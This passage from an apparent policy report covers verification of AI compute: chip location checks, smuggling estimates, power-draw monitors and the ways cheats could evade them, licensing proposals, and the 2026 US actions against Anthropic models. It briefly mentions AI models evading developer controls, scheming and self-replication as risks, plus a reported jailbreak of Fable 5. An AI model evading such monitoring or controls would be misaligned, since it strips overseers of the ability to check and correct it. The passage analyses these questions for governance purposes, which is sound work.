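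One possible defence is to recognise the chip by its tiny manufacturing flaws. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made the processing units inside a chip compete to increase a counter, which they reach in an order that differs from chip to chip. In 480 runs on 24 of Nvidia's H200 chips, this identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two. The result is promising, but the test covered very few chips. Timing may be the harder problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of a third of one percent would be about 10 milliseconds, enough to hide a signal's trip of 1,000 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel list consistent timing as a requirement. A cheat who found a way to run the test faster could also use the time saved to hide a longer distance.

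Older chips could join the system through a software update, but their owners would have to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling the update with important security fixes. They expect this to help against private owners but don't think current chips could resist a determined government. So for now, delay checks are best suited to helping investigators decide where to look. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes this use among others. A delay check doesn't monitor a chip's work or switch it off, though other on-chip mechanisms could.

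### How the United States tracks chips now

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces the rules with a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau's 2027 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up the shortfall, so they want exporters and accredited private auditors to do much of the checking.

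In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell chips in the H200's class to China case by case. Its default had been to refuse them. The exporter must check its customers, including who might use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' technical performance. Both checks happen before shipment, so neither shows where the chips are afterwards.

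The Chip Security Act is meant to fill that gap. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. In June, one of its sponsors offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of verifying that exported data-centre chips had not gone to forbidden destinations. Exporters could use on-site audits, signal-delay checks, or regular statements from a trusted company that keeps the chips under its control. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip.

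That record would be a real chip registry, but with large gaps. The bill doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, which has more AI computing power than any other country. A total-control regime would need the same information about those chips, including the ones in Amazon's and Microsoft's American data centres. The bill also leaves out chips that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres, and it doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or changes to the hardware. The department could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much.

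By July, Senate leaders had put the Chip Security Act into their own draft of the defence package (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed it for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), described this as the last approval the sponsors needed and reported that the text of the package was due within days. The act had not become law as of 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

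One of the two main objections from Nvidia and its industry is that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." That objection has become hard to defend. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's own representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Nvidia has also built a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November it said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. It announced this as part of a wider export-control programme, days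 before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

The other objection comes from Nvidia, which worries that foreign customers will see any tracking as a back door and buy elsewhere. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that delay checks reveal only a rough location, and that the companies would keep the data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This fairly describes what the software does, but a customer who distrusts the American government may not believe it. If enough buyers switched to Huawei, American officials could locate fewer of the world's chips.

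### How many chips have slipped through

In Taiwan in 2025, Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." At a Senate hearing in December 2026, after evidence had been accumulating for some time, he acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Typically, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

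The most quoted total is 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. It comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, whose researchers inferred it from press reports and other indirect evidence. The figure is their median, within a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund repeats it as an estimate, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, without saying how uncertain it is. Scher and colleagues guess that smugglers had brought in 100,000 to 1 million H100s in total by late 2025.

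These ranges are too wide to establish the exact size of the trade, but even the low end would matter to a total-control regime. On MIRI's assumptions, 10,000 H100s working together could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and 140,000 could do it in eight days. The real chips are probably scattered among many buyers, who would have to pool them first. Still, if a treaty took effect tomorrow, some chips would already belong to owners with practice at hiding them.

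Inspections have not always caught the smugglers either. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the real servers, so they filled the site to be inspected with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials and make sure the equipment works.

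Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a more ambiguous case. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether the company, which had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips, was helping China get around the export rules. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no diversion. Even if all the chips were where they were supposed to be, Chinese customers could have been using them over the internet, which the export rules generally allowed and no location check would detect. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the December defence package, would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

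### Phones, gaming cards and scattered clusters

Nobody is proposing to register every processor that can run AI. MIRI's draft treaty would require governments only to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of hardware, because MIRI expects few chips to remain outside clusters once the clusters are registered. But consumer hardware adds up. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs about a sixth as many operations per second as an H100, so a hundred of them would match about sixteen H100s.

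Training a frontier model would take far more than that. Plan A estimates that it would require 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. A project that size could hardly stay secret if it relied on volunteers. If someone hijacked the devices instead, many owners would notice that their phones were always hot and out of battery.

Communication is a large part of the difficulty. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold only 1/250 of it. During training, the machines also have to keep sending each other their changes to the weights. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need 44 hours to send one complete set of changes.

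Engineers have reduced this traffic by sending updates less often and compressing them. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run when it finished in early 2026, had 72 billion weights and took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is only about 1/200 of President Biden's reporting threshold, but already half of MIRI's limit.

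Both runs used data-centre chips, so the nearer danger is a network of modest clusters rather than of phones. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They expect anyone cheating on a ban to spread a large run over many sites, and suggest that governments may have to monitor even fairly small ones. On MIRI's assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need at least 200 separate sets of sixteen H100s running for a full year. Satellite images and electricity records would not reveal any one of these sites, so investigators would have to trace purchases or internet traffic, or hope for a tip-off.

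## Could inspectors tell what a data centre is computing?

A data centre full of H100s can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, and neither a chip registry nor a satellite would show the difference. MIRI's agreement allows answering questions but bans training runs above a certain size, so inspectors need some way to check the computing itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, splits the problem into two claims that an operator has to prove. The first is that the declared work is what the operator says it is and follows the rules. The second is that there is no large amount of undeclared work, on known or hidden chips. Even a flawless check of the declared work would not reveal a job that the operator left out. A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so the system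 is only about as good as that check.

"Large" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, which is already four times MIRI's limit for a training run. So most of the methods below are designed to catch bigger violations than the ones MIRI wants to catch.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

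One way to test a declaration is to repeat some of the work. Training suits this well, because developers save copies of the half-trained model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Combining the procedure in Baker and colleagues with one from Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led from Oxford, gives roughly these steps:

1. During the run, the operator sends inspectors a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of the code, the data and each checkpoint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but if the operator later swaps in different contents, it will no longer match.
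2. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some intervals between checkpoints at random.
3. The operator supplies the real files for those intervals to a computer that both sides trust, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
4. The computer starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two are far apart, the operator has some explaining to do.

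For inference, the trusted computer reruns a random sample of users' prompts and checks that the declared model gives the declared answers.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals and the operator has falsified 2% of them. If inspectors rerun 150, they will hit at least one false interval with probability

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

This repeats only 1.5% of the original computation. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the run. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records.

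Sampling is much worse at catching a rare lie. If only one interval in 10,000 is false, 150 checks will find it 1.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests that take little enough computing to apply to every interval, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights. Even an honest rerun won't match the original exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch. In some training experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. But the tests are heuristics, and nobody has proved that they would expose every false declaration.

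### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or "layers", of which three rely on hardware and three on people. They think each could eventually support both claims on its own.

Network taps record the data that passes between chips, between servers, or between a data centre and the outside world. Both sides would examine the taps before installing them, and a trusted computer would compare the recordings with the declared work. The taps would keep only a random sample, because a connection between servers can carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The traffic can include highly sensitive information, such as model weights, algorithms and users' messages.

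The design by Cankaya and colleagues would expose much less. Their device would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world and send inspectors only fingerprints of the traffic. The operator would receive a copy of what is sent, to confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The device doesn't exist yet, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It wouldn't stop a secret job from running, though it should make it hard to get the results out. The device would therefore be more useful against a company that wants to sell or share a forbidden model than against a model that is dangerous while still inside the building.

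Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as the power a chip draws. Inspectors would read sealed meters on site, under the operator's supervision. They could learn how busy the chips are and perhaps what kind of work they are doing, but could not see the weights or the data. They would then compare the computation they estimate from the readings with what the operator declared. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of theoretical speed would perform about 10^25 FLOP. If the operator declares 8 × 10^24 and reruns support that figure, roughly 2 × 10^24 is left over. The operator may have run a secret job, or the chips may have run at 31% of theoretical speed instead of 40%. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload and the hardware. That remainder is twice MIRI's training limit but only about 0.2% of Aguirre's, so this accounting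 is far better suited to a high cap.

More detailed power readings can help. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned what the permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. Earlier classifiers, which had also learned from examples of training, were 97% to 98% accurate on ordinary work, but one caught only 43% of training under a disguise it had not seen.

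This is the best result so far, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would be about 6,000 times larger. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. With a sensor on each of 10,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too little data to estimate the rate, and a real system could combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone, but someone would have to show that this works. The method also needs a good recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave something out of the recording, the alarm sounds almost constantly and they notice the mistake. If the recording is contaminated, the monitor can miss training without any outward sign. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all.

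Whistleblower programmes depend on staff who know about a violation and are willing to report it. As a rough guide to how many people might have to keep quiet about one, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send employees to an office the inspectors control, so that a visit doesn't mark anyone out as an informer. There, employees could check the company's declarations against what they know. Because employees also know valuable trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on which topics they may discuss.

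In interviews, inspectors question employees who haven't come forward, and look for contradictions. Interviews pose a similar risk to trade secrets, which an agreed list of questions would also limit. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking. These methods work without the target country's cooperation, but they are the most adversarial, since no agreed procedure limits what the agencies take. Other countries may find the evidence hard to check.

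All three layers get weaker as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people need to know about a secret project. AI already does most of the coding, though managers and data-centre technicians would still know something. Harack and colleagues think evidence from personnel is too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, though they agree that governments could quickly set up programmes to gather it.

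The remaining layer is the chip, which would log its own activity and sign reports for the inspectors. It offers the most complete view because it handles the code and data directly, but for the same reason a security flaw in the chip could expose all of it.

### What a chip could report or refuse

Chips could have three kinds of built-in mechanism. A meter counts the operations a chip performs. In attestation, the chip uses a secret key to sign a report about itself, such as which software it is running. A licence check slows or stops the chip unless it regularly receives valid permission.

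*Resourced Authority* (2026) describes how the three could fit together. An authority signs a licence with a compute budget and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature without going online, counts down the budget as it works, and stops when the budget runs out. The budget has to be in units the chip can count, such as FLOP or running time. Signed reports can show that a particular model used a particular amount of compute, but not whether the result was harmful, so someone still has to test the model.

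Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated how close 20 such mechanisms are to working. The table draws mainly on those ratings.

| Mechanism | Stage | What there is so far |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reports about a chip's software | On sale | Nvidia's H100 has this for the security of cloud customers. Using it to check on a hostile government needs more research |
| Signed certificates of how a model was trained | Early prototype | Developers have released a limited open-source version |
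| Confidential safety tests on a chip | Pilot | Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined |
| Tamper-resistant metering | Design | Existing chips have performance counters, but engineers built them for debugging |
| Off-switch with an expiring licence | Design | One proposal puts thousands of tiny locks on a chip; another cuts its speed to 1% when the licence expires |
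| Training that needs several governments' signatures | Idea | No prototype |

The confidential-computing systems that Ansari surveyed are already on sale, but they protect work on only one chip at a time, while frontier training uses thousands together. Nvidia has said that later chips will support larger groups.

Joint control by rival states is the least developed idea, and it is unclear whether both states should have to sign to keep the chips running or to shut them down. If the chips run only while both the United States and China keep renewing the licence, either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. That would be a powerful deterrent, but few governments would accept such dependence on a rival. If shutdown needs both signatures, neither state has to fear a sudden cut-off, but a country that cheats can block the shutdown of its own data centres. Requiring signatures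 from a majority of a larger group of governments might be a workable compromise. Designers would also have to decide what happens to a chip when one of the governments doesn't answer.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found much wider disagreement about hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic experts thought that production at scale could begin in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic spoke of "total impossibility".

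Some pessimism about security is justified. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential-computing and related security features, both its own and AMD's. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari argues that the chips don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. Even a rich state would struggle to alter thousands of chips by hand without leaving traces. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious, since it could affect every chip in a production run.

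External devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can keep them simple and attach them to existing chips. Harack and colleagues thought a focused effort might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months. That now looks optimistic, since more than a year later the most advanced results include Kimpson's test on one chip and the design by Cankaya and colleagues. But the effort has also been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work.

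### Inspection without giving away secrets

Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but giving them that access may expose valuable secrets. A company's model weights and algorithms may be its most valuable property, and a military doesn't want a rival to learn what it uses AI for. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some agreements.

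The main proposal is a neutral data centre that rival countries would build, inspect and guard together. The operator being inspected sends in encrypted models and records, and the inspectors send in their tests, which may also be secret. The computers run the tests and release only a result, such as pass or fail, so neither side sees the other's files. Confidential computing does something similar within a chip, but the UN board warns that it probably isn't secure against every state.

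This could plausibly satisfy companies, which already trust cloud providers with sensitive data. Governments have more reason to hesitate. A building that processes the most valuable models of two rival powers would be an obvious target for spies from both, and everyone would have to agree on where to put it. For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest delaying some checks until the information is less sensitive, and keeping AI facilities away from other secret sites so that inspectors have less to see. They also want research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them somewhere undisclosed.

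Users' privacy is a separate problem. A fingerprint is useful only if the operator can later produce the original data, so the operator has to keep everything the fingerprints cover for as long as the agreement requires. For a chatbot, this includes what people typed. Even if the inspectors never read any of it and their computers process only a tiny sample, the company would still hold a huge archive of private conversations that it might otherwise have deleted.

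### What could be verified, and when

The Oxford-led study deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. It supposed that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that militaries use AI for secret work that a treaty would nevertheless have to cover. It reached these judgements in 2025:

| Agreement | Verifiable at once? | After five years of serious effort? |
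|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons are the hardest to check because they move around and no military wants foreigners examining them. The "yes" for data centres is encouraging, but it depends on governments paying for the work and then accepting the equipment. It also means only that inspectors could tell whether an operator followed a rule. They might confirm that a model passed the required safety test even though the test missed what was dangerous about the model.

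Governments that can't wait five years have a cruder option. When inspectors can't establish what some chips are doing, they can have the power cut and make sure it stays off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements. Seven would put inspectors on site, four would attach external monitoring devices, and only three would rerun declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think control of known sites is achievable, and that hidden chips are the harder problem.

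This fallback suits a halt better than it suits Plan A, which needs vast numbers of chips to keep running while both countries monitor them. But even under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would have to either distinguish inference from training or switch off machines doing permitted work. The amount of legitimate computing lost would depend largely on how good the monitoring is when the agreement begins.

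## What would a licence to train or release a model require?

Even if a government can see everything a developer is doing, someone still has to decide whether to allow it. That decision can come when a company buys chips, when it starts a training run, when its own staff begin to use the finished model, or when it offers the model to outsiders. People call approval at any of these stages "AI licensing", but it prevents different things at each stage.

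| Licence to | What the regulator can judge | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Own chips | Who the buyer is and where the chips will go | Whatever the owner then runs on them |
| Train a model | The size of the run, the methods and the developer's security | A model that turns out more capable than anyone expected |
| Use a model internally | The finished model's abilities, as far as tests reveal them | Accidents during training and testing |
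| Release a model | The finished model and its safeguards | Everything the developer has already done with the model in-house |

A regulator can prevent more by licensing training than by licensing release, but it has less information when it decides. It must base a training licence mostly on the size of the run and how far it trusts the developer, while it can base a release licence on tests of the model.

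Most American proposals concentrate on release, but a developer could lose control of a model before then. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others complained of loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent examination before companies deploy a model, "both internally and externally". Licensing internal use is difficult in practice because the developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so the law must distinguish testing a model from putting it to work.

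### What a regulator needs in order to refuse

To refuse an application and enforce the refusal, a regulator needs a definition of the models the law covers, a test, a standard the model must meet, and a penalty for going ahead anyway.

The definition can rest on compute, on abilities or on the size of the developer. Compute is easy to estimate in advance but becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve. A rule based on abilities addresses what people worry about, but a developer has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. A rule based on company size spares start-ups but would miss a small company with an unusually good algorithm.

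Definitions based on ability can also cover more than their drafters intend. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this covers models already on sale. The alternative definition, AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, is narrower, but nobody could safely run a full test for that ability.

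Tests are the weakest part of every scheme. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports mandatory checks but concedes that experts "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". The number of testers matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one proposed framework, warns that a testing requirement would be only as strong as the capacity of the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It adds that with roughly five frontier labs, the government could probably test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

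The most specific proposed standard for blocking a model is in a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

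A court can apply these numbers, but nobody can measure the chance that a new model will kill 50 people. Tests will usually be inconclusive about rare disasters, so who has the burden of proof probably matters more than the exact numbers. If release requires approval, the developer has to wait until it persuades the regulator. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer can go ahead unless the government shows that the danger is imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

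Penalties have to be large to deter companies of this size. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would impose at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A full year of fines at the minimum rate would cost it $365 million, less than 0.03% of that value. Prison sentences put the risk on individual managers, who can't pass it on to shareholders. But no penalty can recover the copies of a model's weights after a company has illegally published them.

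### The June executive order

For months, Trump administration officials dismissed worries about AI and national security. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates their change in attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for a government that had promised light-touch regulation. Some officials spoke of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale.

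The order that Trump signed on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was milder. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
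3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could score low on it and still resist being shut down or help someone make a pathogen. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check where the threshold lies.

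The order calls the framework voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* treats this as explicitly forbidding an FDA-style regime, but the wording is narrower. It creates no new power to license, while section 5 leaves in place every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

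### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company said that the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short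 notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the statement, the technique involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same minor vulnerabilities. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports of a more serious problem. In those reports, another American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the model to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that the government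 did not publish the directive, so outsiders had little basis for deciding which account was right.

The dispute shows why a licensing law needs a published standard. Anthropic argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling every model that has a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. If so, a standard that allows no jailbreaks would effectively ban new releases. But the government may have had a more reasonable standard in mind without stating it.

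The legal basis was new. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a regulation meant to keep exports from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. They also note department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export. Congress is considering a separate bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo asked the department what this meant for the rest of the industry.

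On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. In return, or at least at the same time, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By mid-July, Lutnick had withdrawn the controls on both models, saying in a statement that his department had evaluated the risk of diversion (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the original decision or needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

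The framework is voluntary in law but much less so in practice. A developer that declines to cooperate now knows that the government can take its best model off the market in an evening. On the day of the second letter, another developer showed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. The developer called this a short-term step. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed law requiring approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach."

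That may overstate how settled the approach is. The government backed down within weeks, and its legal theory may not survive a court challenge. But under an informal licence, the developer can't know in advance what will satisfy officials, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on evidence, a competitor's complaint or a political grudge. An official worried about safety also has to describe the problem as an export in order to act on it.

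### Five bills

The bills before Congress would replace this improvisation with a statute. They differ most in what needs permission and in who does the testing.

| Bill | What it would control | Who would test | Main sanctions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Release, unless the developer complies with a federal evaluation programme | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in the Senate |
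| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous models, which the government could block; no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Blocking orders | Original introduced in the House in July; revision released in November |
| MONITOR Act | Release, with approval in advance | Independent organisations | Refusal of approval | Senate introduction announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use and release, under government standards; pace of development | Government evaluators inside companies | Civil penalties, emergency halts, liability | Discussion draft |
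| Sanders–Casar | Advanced AI after a pause; permanent ban on superintelligence | New federal agency | Up to 20 years in prison; closure of the company | Introduced in the House |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a developer to put its model through an Energy Department programme, but a developer that complied could apparently release the model even if the results were worrying. The bill's text at congress.wiki lists self-replication, scheming and automated AI development among the behaviours to study. The department would use what it learned to send Congress a plan for a later law covering standards, certification and licensing. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which supports the bill, the plan is due within 360 days and could include nationalisation.

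The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill. The July version would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in only seven weeks. Bullock thought that draft was the best federal framework yet, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision leaves states free to go further and adds a category of risk for AI that improves itself. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

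Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is the clearest release licence of the five, because no company could release an advanced model without approval. Independent organisations would do the testing, which raises the question of who pays them. Anthropic's draft, which also uses outside evaluators, would reportedly let the labs pay as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

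The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would avoid that problem by putting government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

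The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or limit the inputs to their development, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, but it would have to be strict. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a company may double its training compute each year, its effective compute still grows

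3 × 2 = 6 times a year.

To hold that growth to threefold, the regulator would have to stop the company from increasing its compute. If AI speeds up research on algorithms, even a freeze on compute would allow faster progress than before, unless CAISI also limited the use of AI in research.

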